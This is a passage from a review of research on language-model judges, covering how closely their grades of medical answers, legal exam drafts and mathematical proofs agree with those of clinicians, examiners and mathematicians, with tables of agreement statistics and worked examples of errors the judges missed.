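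The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges' AUCs on MedExpert were between 0.49 and 0.56. They did slightly better on 1,281 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark described below, where the best AUC was 0.66. But the HealthBench labels are weaker evidence, because GPT-4.1 produced them by applying criteria that physicians had written.

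If clinicians had read only the answers that such a judge flagged, they would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Adding graded examples to the prompt made the judges flag more answers, but the best AUC did not improve.

DeLucia and colleagues then compared the reasons the judge and the clinician gave when both called an answer incomplete. The two named the same main omission in 24.6% of cases, and their reasons overlapped partly in 45.2% and not at all in 30.2%. In one case, a pregnant user had asked about lifting weights. The clinician objected that the answer did not warn against weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge faulted it for omitting advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make lifting unsafe. Both concerns are plausible, and a comparison of verdicts alone would count this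 case as agreement. But if a developer used the judge's comments to revise the answer, it would still lack the clinician's warning.

These percentages are approximate, because GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges, did the matching. An answer may also have many gaps, and two clinicians might name different ones. We would need the same percentages for pairs of clinicians to know how much of the mismatch is specific to the model judges.

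When a judge passed an answer that the clinician had marked incomplete, it usually didn't mention the omission. When it failed an answer that the clinician had passed, it usually cited something inessential. With examples in the prompt, the judges identified more of the omissions but more often dismissed them as minor. None of the three judges is a leading model now, and stronger models may identify more omissions, but deciding which ones are dangerous is a separate skill.

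### Physician-written criteria in HealthBench

One way around this problem is to have doctors write down in advance what a good answer should contain. OpenAI did this with 262 physicians for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations released in 2025. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, and a judge, GPT-4.1, grades whether an answer meets each one. The judge then needs much less medical knowledge, since its task is closer to checking whether the answer contains a given piece of advice.

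OpenAI also collected physicians' verdicts to check the judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" from 186 physicians on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Usually two physicians graded each pair. The check used 34 criteria that apply across many conversations, so it is weaker evidence of how well the judge applies criteria written for a single question.

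GPT-4.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the more common verdict doesn't dominate. DeLucia and colleagues quote 0.79 for the same grader, but 0.709 is closer to the ranges that Li, Akhtar and colleagues report. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.44, well below GPT-4.1.

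The macro F1 score does not determine the false positive rate. With 77% of criteria met, a judge that accepts 88% of the met criteria and 48% of the unmet ones has a macro F1 of about 0.71, and so does a judge that accepts 75% of the met criteria and 23% of the unmet ones. The first judge would wrongly accept about twice as many unmet criteria as the second. Anyone using HealthBench to look for unsafe answers would want to know which of the two GPT-4.1 resembles.

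The physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the combinations. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the causes but could not explain most of the disagreement. Differences between strict and lenient physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria explained much of the rest. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good answers and disagree on borderline ones, but this is partly because quality was measured from the same verdicts.

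The odds that doctors would disagree were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Uncertainty in the medicine itself did not raise the odds compared with conversations that had no uncertainty. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation, but the results suggest that disagreement between doctors does not always mean medical opinion is divided.

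### Whether doctors' own disagreement excuses the judge

On average grades, language-model judges sometimes disagree with doctors no more than doctors disagree with each other. In HealthBench, agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between physicians and between the model and physicians. In MedHELM, a collection of medical tests for language models, a panel of judges had a correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. If a developer wants an average score over many answers and would have accepted any one doctor's grades, such a judge is a reasonable substitute.

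The argument is weaker for answers that could hurt someone, because these are usually rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 answers contain a dangerous error, and a judge accepts all 20 but otherwise grades exactly as a second doctor would. Its agreement with the first doctor would be at most two percentage points lower than the second doctor's. That difference would be easy to miss where doctors already disagree on more than a fifth of cases.

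Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested whether planting a mistake in a medical answer changes the score a judge gives it. They had a model insert a single mistake into answers written by OpenAI's o3 and leave the rest unchanged. The mistakes included wrong doses, missed contraindications and false reassurance about symptoms that needed attention. A judge then scored both versions against the same criteria. On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the planted mistakes often left the score unchanged. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no detectable difference to the score.

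Clinical reviewers usually considered the errors serious. Twelve reviewers, including doctors, medical students and a pharmacist, examined 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of their reviews, they said the mistake would change the diagnosis or the patient's management. The two reviewers agreed on the seriousness of the error in 69.2% of the answers.

This failure exposes a gap in HealthBench's comparison with physicians. Suppose a criterion is met if the answer recommends a certain drug, and the answer recommends it at a lethal dose. A physician and a judge could both correctly mark the criterion as met, even though the answer would endanger the patient. The comparison tests whether the judge applies the criteria as a physician would, but not whether a physician who was free to raise any objection would call the answer safe.

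Farrow and colleagues found that criteria work best when they name the fact to check. In a separate test on 490 pairs of correct and false answers, a judge with highly specific criteria scored 0.792 on the hardest pairs, where guessing would score 0.5. Without the criteria about particular facts, the same judge scored 0.662, and the share of pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%.

Two doctors with different training will often miss different things, so a second opinion is useful. A language-model judge, however, may have learned from much the same text as the model it grades, and so may lack the same knowledge. Li, Akhtar and colleagues call this "shared ignorance" and cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. In 27 of the 49 studies they reviewed, all the judges came from OpenAI's GPT family. A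 trial with three experts could easily miss shared ignorance about a rare disease or an unusual drug interaction.

A judge's agreement with people can also fall sharply when the material changes. Li, Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. Its kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on concepts in their original form and 0.24 on concepts that the researchers had altered.

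Trials for clinical use should therefore include answers with known dangerous errors among the hard cases. Farrow and colleagues caught some of the missed errors by adding criteria for known types of mistake and by checking claims against retrieved medical sources. The added criteria help only with mistakes someone has anticipated, and both methods also produced objections to the original answers.

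## Agreement with lawyers and examiners on legal work

Language-model judges now grade law exam answers, bar-exam essays and draft judgments written by other models. They assess how well a text applies the law to the facts, which is a different task from deciding a real case. Lawyers, like doctors, disagree about borderline answers, but in law two opposite conclusions can both deserve a pass.

### What makes a legal answer hard to grade

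Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade open-ended legal answers, describes two rules of German examination law. Examiners must not mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if it differs from the model solution. They also must not penalize the same mistake twice. If a candidate wrongly concludes early on that a contract is void, examiners must not deduct marks again because later steps follow from that conclusion. A language-model judge that only compares an answer with a reference could break both rules. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on either.

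*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, tells its judges to credit a departure from the reference solution only if it is legally sound. The reference solution covers only its writer's line of argument, so the judge has to work out the law for any other argument without its help. The judge also has to apply the law of the right country, because an argument that is sound in one jurisdiction may not be in another.

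Human graders also find it hard to grade legal work consistently. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 means that grades reflect only differences between the essays. Averaging the grades of all 17 raised the reliability to 0.96. On 15 German practice exams, each marked by 15 or 16 people using the same model solution, the highest and lowest grades for an exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18. Two randomly chosen markers would usually differ by less, but a pass needs only 4 points, so a gap that large can decide whether a candidate passes.

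### The Polish adjudicators' exam

A fluent legal text can also contain a wrong rule. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a judgment on an appeal by a company whose bid the contracting authority had rejected. The official examining committee graded the drafts by its usual standards, with a pass mark of 50 out of 100. GPT-4o then graded the same drafts, using the committee's criteria and a summary of the correct legal analysis.

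| Author of the draft | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three drafts and would have disqualified them for fundamental errors regardless of their scores. All three drafts named a panel of three adjudicators when the case called for one. Claude's draft cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1's draft relied on earlier rulings that had little to do with the dispute and, in the committee's words, "invented a problem not present in the case".

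The committee also warned of "deceptive fluency". GPT-4.1's draft looked so much like a professional judgment that it at first impressed the examiners. GPT-4o and the committee nearly agreed on the style and language of the two stronger drafts, giving them 8 and 7 points out of 10, but they disagreed about the law.

GPT-4o had the information to catch at least some of the errors. The committee faulted the drafts for misreading Article 107(3) of the procurement act, and GPT-4o's prompt included an analysis that named Article 107(2) as the provision that settled the case. In the small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, giving GPT-4 a reference answer sharply reduced its errors. But comparing a final number with a reference is much easier than checking a dozen legal points against several pages of argument.

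The committee knew that models had written the drafts, which may have made it harsher, although its members said the drafts were too poor for this to matter. Its zero for legal provisions also accounts for a large part of the gap between its scores and GPT-4o's. Without that criterion, GPT-4o's scores would be 60, 62 and 57 out of 70, and the committee's 37, 30 and 8. Harshness cannot easily explain why GPT-4o's scores span only 5 points when the committee's span 29. This narrow range is a problem because a developer can correct for scores that are uniformly too high, but not for scores that are nearly the same for every draft.

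Three drafts and one judge are too few to show how often this happens. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might well notice an article that does not exist.

### One omission, two readings

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and had several examiners grade the same Thai bar exam answers. First, eight models and 42 people, mostly students preparing for the bar, answered three essay questions on partnership and company law. The examiners did not know that any candidate was a model. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the people 12.0.

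Akarajaradwong and colleagues then took 15 of the answers and had three examiners and 26 models grade each one. Every grader had the question, the official grading regulation, a reference answer and the candidate's answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which extends kappa to more than two graders and to numerical scores. Alpha was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro).

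Three answers to one question produced most of the difference. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion but did not name section 1023/1 of the commercial code, an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. The reference answer treats that section as decisive. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2 points out of 10, and the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The regulation allows at most 1 point for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but does not specify which applies when the decisive section is missing. Without these three answers, the examiners' alpha rises to 0.73, close to the models' 0.79.

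The three leading models noticed the omission every time, so they and the examiners disagreed only about how many points to deduct for it. These models gave the answers between 5.5 and 7 points. Of all 26 models, 22 gave average scores at or near those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently took the strict view. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, with scores of 0.5, 1 and 5.5.

A developer who picks the model that agrees best with the examiners' average will get the lenient reading without having chosen it. A law school that wants the strict reading would have to state in the rubric that an answer fails if it omits the decisive section. The evidence that models generally lean toward the lenient reading is still slight, because all three answers depend on the same section of the same code. It is also unclear how many Thai examiners would share the strict view, since only one examiner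 here took it.

Two of the smaller models had cruder faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave every one of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini noted that the reasoning in the disputed answers was wrong or incomplete but still gave them high scores because their conclusions were right.

### Whether better candidates were better judges

The eight models that had sat the exam were also among the 26 judges, so the researchers could compare the two roles. They scored each judge by

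Δ = (r_B + r_C) / 2 − r_A

where r_A is the correlation between the judge's scores and those of the strict examiner, and r_B and r_C are its correlations with the other two. A high Δ means that a judge sides with the majority against the strict examiner. The last column below is a plainer measure, the average of the three published correlations.

| Model | Exam score (of 30) | Δ | Average correlation with the three examiners |
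|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 20 | +0.14 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | +0.05 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 16 | +0.07 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Speciale | 12 | +0.22 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 11 | −0.29 | 0.48 |
| GLM-5 | 9 | +0.26 | 0.55 |
| Minimax M2.5 | 9 | +0.30 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8 | +0.36 | 0.49 |

Grok had the lowest exam score but was the strongest judge by Δ. The correlation between exam score and Δ was −0.34 across the eight models and −0.90 without Qwen. Akarajaradwong and colleagues call the result exploratory and note that it is not statistically significant. They nevertheless conclude that choosing judges by exam performance would have picked the wrong models.

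That conclusion depends on treating Δ as a measure of quality, but Δ falls whenever a judge agrees with the strict examiner, even on the 12 answers that were not in dispute. Gemini has a low Δ because it agreed fairly well with all three examiners. If judges are ranked by average correlation instead, the three best candidates are also the three best judges, and the correlation between judging and exam score is about +0.68. With eight models, this result is nearly as fragile as the original finding, but it suggests the opposite.

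Every judge had the reference answer, so neither figure is much evidence of how well a judge grades questions it cannot answer. When the three leading models graded without the reference answer, their alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.47.

### Larger studies of student exams

Larger studies from 2026 are more encouraging, at least where the judge has a detailed rubric. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's grades with those of US law professors and found correlations of up to 0.93 when the model had such a rubric. According to *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), the study covered 205 student submissions from four final exams, and the correlation reached at most 0.80 without explicit guidance. A detailed rubric describes what a particular grader was looking for, so the 0.93 is good evidence that GPT-5 can apply a given professor's standard,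 but another professor might have set a different one. The correlation also does not show whether GPT-5's grades were too high or too low overall.

Al Zubaer and colleagues tested 27 models on 87 German student exams. The best weighted kappa in public law was 0.91, equal to the average agreement between the course instructor and assistants who had the rubric. In criminal law, the best was 0.60. An earlier attempt on the same criminal-law exams, which used older models and gave them neither a rubric nor a sample solution, found correlations of at most about 0.06.

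The public-law figure will partly reflect luck, because it is the best result from 27 models and four kinds of prompt, on only 16 answers to a single case. The criminal-law figure rests on 71 answers, also to a single case, but these were take-home papers about four times as long, and someone other than the instructor who set the exam wrote the rubric. Any of these differences could have lowered agreement, so the comparison does not establish that criminal law is harder to grade.

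Judges do better still when a legal question has a short official answer. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, two of the researchers checked a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers, with the official answers and relevant laws in front of them:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 61.2% | 10.8% |
| Wrong answers | 0.9% | 27.1% |

The judge accepted 85% of the right answers and only about 3% of the wrong ones, for a kappa of about 0.74. It mostly erred by rejecting correct but vague answers. The raters needed no legal training for this task, so the result does not apply to essays in which the candidate must choose between competing rules.

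### Validation on a few dozen cases

Many legal benchmarks rely on language-model judges that experts have checked only briefly. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 7,351 Chinese cases in which a party appealed. Models draft the appeal court's judgment, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores each draft from 0 to 5 on four aspects. Four legal experts checked DeepSeek-V3.2's judging on 50 cases. Kappa was 0.452 on whether the first verdict should be reversed, which would mean that the model and the experts agreed on about 73% of cases if each had chosen reversal half the time. The rank correlations between the model's scores and the experts' were 0.77 for the verdict, 0.71 for reasoning, 0.63 for the use of statutes and 0.45 for the facts.

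Yang and colleagues call this agreement robust and stress that all four correlations are highly significant, but that means only that the correlations are unlikely to be zero. With 50 cases, the true correlation for the facts could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65. They do not report how well the four experts agreed with one another on these scores, so it is hard to tell whether 0.45 is poor or close to the best possible. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote the benchmark's annotations, and experts reviewed only the roughly 5% in which it had reported low confidence. If it misread a case when annotating, it might well misread the case in the same way when judging.

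An even smaller comparison used ten European human-rights cases. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026), two programs and a lawyer each picked out the passages in every case that pointed to a violation. A second lawyer then judged whether each of the 30 sets of passages supported finding a violation and was enough to establish one. Three older open models answered the same questions. Their agreement with the second lawyer, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, and the highest value had a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. The models judged extracts, many of them broken fragments, so the results are only indirect evidence about grading legal writing.

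The same researchers found serious errors in the labels of older human-rights datasets. One training set listed 3,549 cases as having no violation, but only 652 belonged in that category. Most of the others were cases that the court had found wholly or partly inadmissible, which is different from finding no violation. A test that used those labels as its standard would have counted a language-model judge's correct answers on the mislabelled cases as errors.

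More expert grades would narrow the confidence intervals, but the choice of answers matters as much. A useful legal trial would plant mistakes in good answers, as the medical experiment did. It would replace the decisive article with a similar one that does not apply, then check whether the score falls. It should also include well-argued answers that differ from the reference, because a judge could catch every planted mistake by rejecting whatever does not match the reference.

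## Agreement with mathematicians on proofs and worked solutions

Mathematics should suit a language-model judge better than law does, because experts rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is valid. But the judge's reliability depends on the task. Comparing a final answer with a known one is almost clerical. Grading a written proof is much harder, especially without a reference solution or a marking scheme that awards points for particular steps.

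### Matching a final answer

Even final answers can be awkward for a simple program to compare. If the reference answer is (−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞), a candidate who writes "all real numbers except −4" is right, but the two look nothing alike. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, gave this task to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They altered 400 olympiad problems so that models could not rely on memory, and had Gemini compare two models' final answers with the reference answers. Experts graded the same 800 answers:

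| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 517 | 8 | 525 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 274 | 275 |

The judge's kappa with the experts works out at about 0.98, higher than in any of the medical or legal comparisons.

But a right answer can come from a bad argument. One problem in the same paper is to find every strictly increasing function g that takes all real values and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form g(x) = ax + b, found that only g(x) = 5x works, and called it the only solution. The answer is correct, but o3 never ruled out functions whose graphs are not straight lines, which is most of the proof. Answer matching would give this solution full credit, while an olympiad examiner would give it few points or none.

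### What a judge must notice in a proof

Grading a proof means checking every inference, and a single false one can be hard to see. Another of Luong and colleagues' problems concerns positive numbers x, y, z and t with 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The task is to prove that x² + y² + z² + t² ≥ xyzt. One model's solution began like this:

1. The problem states that 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt.
2. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^(1/4).
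3. Substituting line 2 into line 1 gives 8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt.

Lines 1 and 2 are true, but line 3 does not follow from them. The first two lines show that 2(x + y + z + t) is at least as large as each of two quantities, but they don't show which of those quantities is larger. If x = 20 and the other numbers are 1, the condition holds because 46 ≥ 20, but line 3 becomes 16.9 ≥ 20, which is false.

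The mistake is easy to miss because the result is true. Even in the counterexample, the squares add up to 403, far more than the product xyzt, which is 20, so a judge that tests the conclusion on a few numbers will find nothing wrong. Line 3 would also finish the proof, because it implies that xyzt is at most 16, and then the sum of the squares is at least 4(xyzt)^(1/2), which is at least xyzt.

The argument therefore leaves out every case in which xyzt is greater than 16. A correct proof can deal with those cases in a line or two. The condition implies that the sum of the four numbers is at least xyzt/2, and the sum of their squares is at least a quarter of the square of their sum. So the sum of the squares is at least (xyzt)²/16, which is more than xyzt when xyzt is greater than 16.

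The human grader gave the solution 0 out of 7. The language-model judge, which had a reference solution, repeated line 3 without marking it as an error. A formal proof checker would have rejected the line, but only after someone had translated the proof into the checker's language.

### Grading with a reference solution

That judge was ProofAutoGrader, Gemini 2.5 Pro given a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem. Luong and colleagues compared it with experts on 840 proofs, one by each of 14 models for each of 60 problems. The judge's average scores for the models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. Across 170 systems that Google DeepMind had built while preparing for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the correlation was 0.87.

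Luong and colleagues nevertheless advise people to check individual grades. ProofAutoGrader tended to score too high, though it could also be too harsh on unusual solutions. In one geometry problem, a model used an approach the guidelines had not anticipated and left a condition out of its main lemma. The expert considered the condition easy to supply and gave 6 points, while ProofAutoGrader marked the lemma as false and gave 0.

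A judge can be good on average and still often wrong about single proofs, as the error counts in Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, make clear. Grayzel used 1,000 expert-graded proofs that Luong and colleagues had released. Three inexpensive open-weight models graded each one with a reference solution but no marking scheme. A proof passed only if all three models gave it at least 6 points out of 7:

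| | Judges pass | Judges fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 265 | 76 | 341 |
| Experts fail | 45 | 614 | 659 |

The judges were wrong on 121 proofs, about one in eight. Their true positive rate is 78% and their false positive rate is 7%, which is good enough to rank models that differ widely. For example, if 14 models each wrote 30 proofs, their true pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 65%, and the judges erred independently at these rates, the expected correlation between true and reported pass rates would be about 0.93. ProofAutoGrader happens to have the same correlation on the advanced problems.

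The result depends heavily on how much the models' scores differ. If the true pass rates run only from 20% to 30%, the same judges reach a correlation of less than 0.4. On Luong and colleagues' advanced problems, the experts' average scores ran from 2.9% to 65.7%, which made the models fairly easy to tell apart. Two successive versions of one model would usually have much closer scores.

### Cheap judges and frontier judges

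Grayzel's main question was whether a good judge of proofs has to be expensive. On a random 200 of the proofs, these were the results for four judges working alone:

| Judge | Agreement with experts on pass or fail | Kappa | Cost of 200 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | 0.72 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | 0.66 | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.68 | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 0.66 | $7.07 |

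A judge that failed every proof would have agreed with the mathematicians 71.5% of the time, with a kappa of zero. The order of the four judges means little, since GPT-OSS averaged only 85.1% over four runs. But the results give reasonable confidence that neither cheap model is more than five points worse than the expensive ones.

The best judge among the three cheap models depended on which proofs they graded. DeepSeek ranked first, GPT-OSS second and Gemma third on the full 1,000 proofs, but the order was reversed on a separate set of 435 competition proofs. A developer who picks a judge from a published ranking could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

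Error rates also depend on how the judges' verdicts are combined. Requiring only two passes out of three, instead of all three, reduced the number of valid proofs wrongly failed from 76 to 30 but raised the number of flawed proofs passed from 45 to 107. Requiring all three is safer when passing a flawed proof does more harm than failing a valid one, as it usually does in training.

The reference solution probably explains much of the cheap judges' success. Grayzel cites a study by Naik and colleagues in which judges had no reference and cheap models were about 10% less accurate than frontier ones.

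### What a marking scheme adds

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured the value of each kind of help. Experts scored 435 proofs of 145 competition problems from 0 to 7, and several models then scored the proofs with different materials in the prompt. For o3, the results were:

| Material given to the judge | Average error, in points | Within one point of the experts | Average score minus experts' score |
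|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.68 | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 65.3% | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | 76.5% | −0.01 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. Without either, o3 overscored the worst proofs the most, adding an average of 1.7 points to those that deserved 2 or fewer. DeepSeek-R1, a weaker judge, overscored by an average of 2.58 points with neither and 0.73 with both.

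Ma and colleagues' final judge, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 scores with both materials in the prompt. Its score was within one point of the experts' on 77.7% of proofs, while two experts were within one point of each other on 87.5%. This comparison somewhat favours the judge, because it used the same marking schemes as the experts and was less accurate with different ones. The experts could also consult an AI-written assessment while grading, which may have moved their scores closer to a model's.

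ProofGrader was useful for choosing among proofs. Given 16 attempts by o3 at each of 29 problems, it picked proofs that experts scored at 4.14 on average. Picking the best proof every time would have averaged 4.62. A version of o3 that could only call each proof correct or incorrect picked proofs that averaged 2.48, partly because it could not rank proofs it put in the same category.

Weak proofs are much easier to grade. On proofs by two small models, ProofGrader came within one point of the experts' grades 93.1% of the time, because about 70% of those proofs deserved zero. This is one more reason to test a judge on proofs by the models whose work it will grade.

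### Grading without a reference or a marking scheme

Research mathematics usually comes with no reference solution, and judges do considerably worse without one. Luong and colleagues gave several models only the problems and the 1,000 proofs, and asked them to classify each proof as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The four categories were roughly equal in size, so guessing would succeed about 25% of the time. The best judge, o3, was right on 54.0% of the proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model behind ProofAutoGrader, on 44.3%. Comparing these results with ProofAutoGrader's correlation of 0.93 overstates the value of the missing materials, because the four-way test also scores each verdict individually, while the correlation uses averages over 30 problems.

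Judges struggle partly because they have trouble measuring how far an unfinished proof has got. In *REFGRADER*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 385 solutions to problems from the 2025 IMO and its American counterpart. Its scores differed from the human scores by an average of 2.32 points out of 7, while giving every proof the average score would have reduced the difference to 1.87 points. Gemini's scores still had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ones, because it ranked many of the proofs correctly even though it gave the poor ones too much credit. It was much better at separating nearly complete proofs from the rest.

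Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that a judge may be able to solve a problem by one method without knowing whether an unfinished attempt by another method could lead to a solution. They therefore collect many reference solutions and find the group most similar to the attempt. The judge then breaks a solution from that group into its main ideas, divides the seven points among them and grades the attempt against this rubric. The resulting grades agreed with human grades better than those from a single prompt, but the method requires someone to have solved the problem already, preferably in several ways.

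### University proofs

Olympiad problems have established marking traditions, which most university mathematics lacks. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 272 problems from advanced undergraduate and early graduate courses, ranging from complex analysis to graph theory. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading them. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, meaning it was complete apart from minor gaps in the explanation. Seven language-model judges then graded the proofs using rubrics the experts had revised.

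The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Three of the judges compare with them as follows:

| Judge | Share passed | False positive rate | True positive rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 91% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 88% | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 98% | 0.28 |

The kappas, and the true positive rates for GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama, were calculated from the published rates. DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' overall pass rate, but only because its two kinds of error partly cancelled out. It passed about two-fifths of the flawed proofs and failed about one-eighth of the valid ones. GPT-5.2 Pro was better at judging individual proofs, but it still passed more than a third of those the experts had failed.

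Experts do not always agree on advanced proofs either. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), people graded models' answers to 11 graduate problems in graph theory, and kappa between pairs of graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. GPT-5.2 Pro's kappa of 0.56 is towards the bottom of that range, but that figure comes from different proofs, and the graph-theory sample is small.

The 38% false positive rate is much higher than the 7% in Grayzel's experiment, partly because Grayzel's judges had reference solutions and had to be unanimous. More of the difference probably comes from how convincing the flawed proofs were, which affects any judge's false positive rate. Many failed olympiad proofs make little progress, while Gonzalez and colleagues found many university proofs, especially in analysis, that were sound in outline but had a subtle and fatal gap.

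Judges were too generous in some fields and too strict in others. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, Llama's average score was 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen 2.5 Max's was 0.30 above. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 too high, depending on the field. But in complex analysis, Grok 4's scores were 0.15 below the experts' and DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 below, apparently because they marked down work that skipped routine steps of a standard integral. Subtracting a fixed amount from a judge's scores could therefore make them more accurate in one field but less accurate in another.

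Gonzalez and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. Its correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67, and they conclude that better instructions will do little to improve judges. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the experts had not graded by the stricter rubric, so their grades can't be used to measure how well the judge applied it. The large gains that Ma and colleagues obtained from marking schemes are also evidence against the claim. Having a detailed marking scheme may matter much more than how strictly the instructions are worded.

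### Exam answers by real students

These proofs all came from models, but *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on answers written by people. It used 224 handwritten answers from high-school exams, converted to text, with 16 answers for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry, sequences and conic sections. Leading models solve high-school mathematics almost perfectly, and each judge also had a reference answer with points for each step, so inability to do the mathematics should not have limited the judges.

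For comparison, Mao and colleagues had a range of smaller models answer the same problems in the role of a student. Human experts graded these 224 answers by the same process as the real ones.

| Judge | Exact match, students | Exact match, models | Off by 2+ points, students | Off by 2+ points, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
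| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person regraded 50 of the students' answers, giving the original score in 82% of cases and never differing from it by two points or more. The sample is small, but it makes a true rate of such differences above about 7% unlikely. The best judge differed by two points or more 26.3% of the time, so ambiguity in the marking scheme cannot explain most of the judges' errors.

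Every judge did better on the models' answers than on the students'. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the unpredictability of human mistakes. They gave a small language model the beginning of each faulty answer and recorded the highest probability it assigned to any word or symbol in the next step. The average was 0.11 for students and 0.33 for models. This fits their explanation but does not establish it, since students' work may also be harder to grade for other reasons. For example, students may skip more steps, so that a grader has to decide whether a missing step deserves credit.

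Untidy presentation does not seem to be the main cause of the grading errors. Mao and colleagues took 72 answers that Gemini had badly misgraded and rewrote them in a standard format, keeping the reasoning. Gemini was still off by at least two points on 64 of them. Changes to the prompt did not help much either. Asking Gemini to verify the work before scoring it raised the share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. Gemini and Qwen matched the experts' exact score less than 40% of the time, even when given two graded answers to the same problem as examples.

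Because there were only 14 problems, the exact percentages could change considerably on another exam. The best judge matched the experts' exact score on about two-thirds of the models' answers, which is the more relevant result for someone who wants to grade models rather than students.

### Finding an error and deciding what it costs

A judge can give a flawed proof too many points either because it missed the flaw or because it noticed the flaw and took off too little. Comparing scores does not show which happened, but the judge's written explanation often does.

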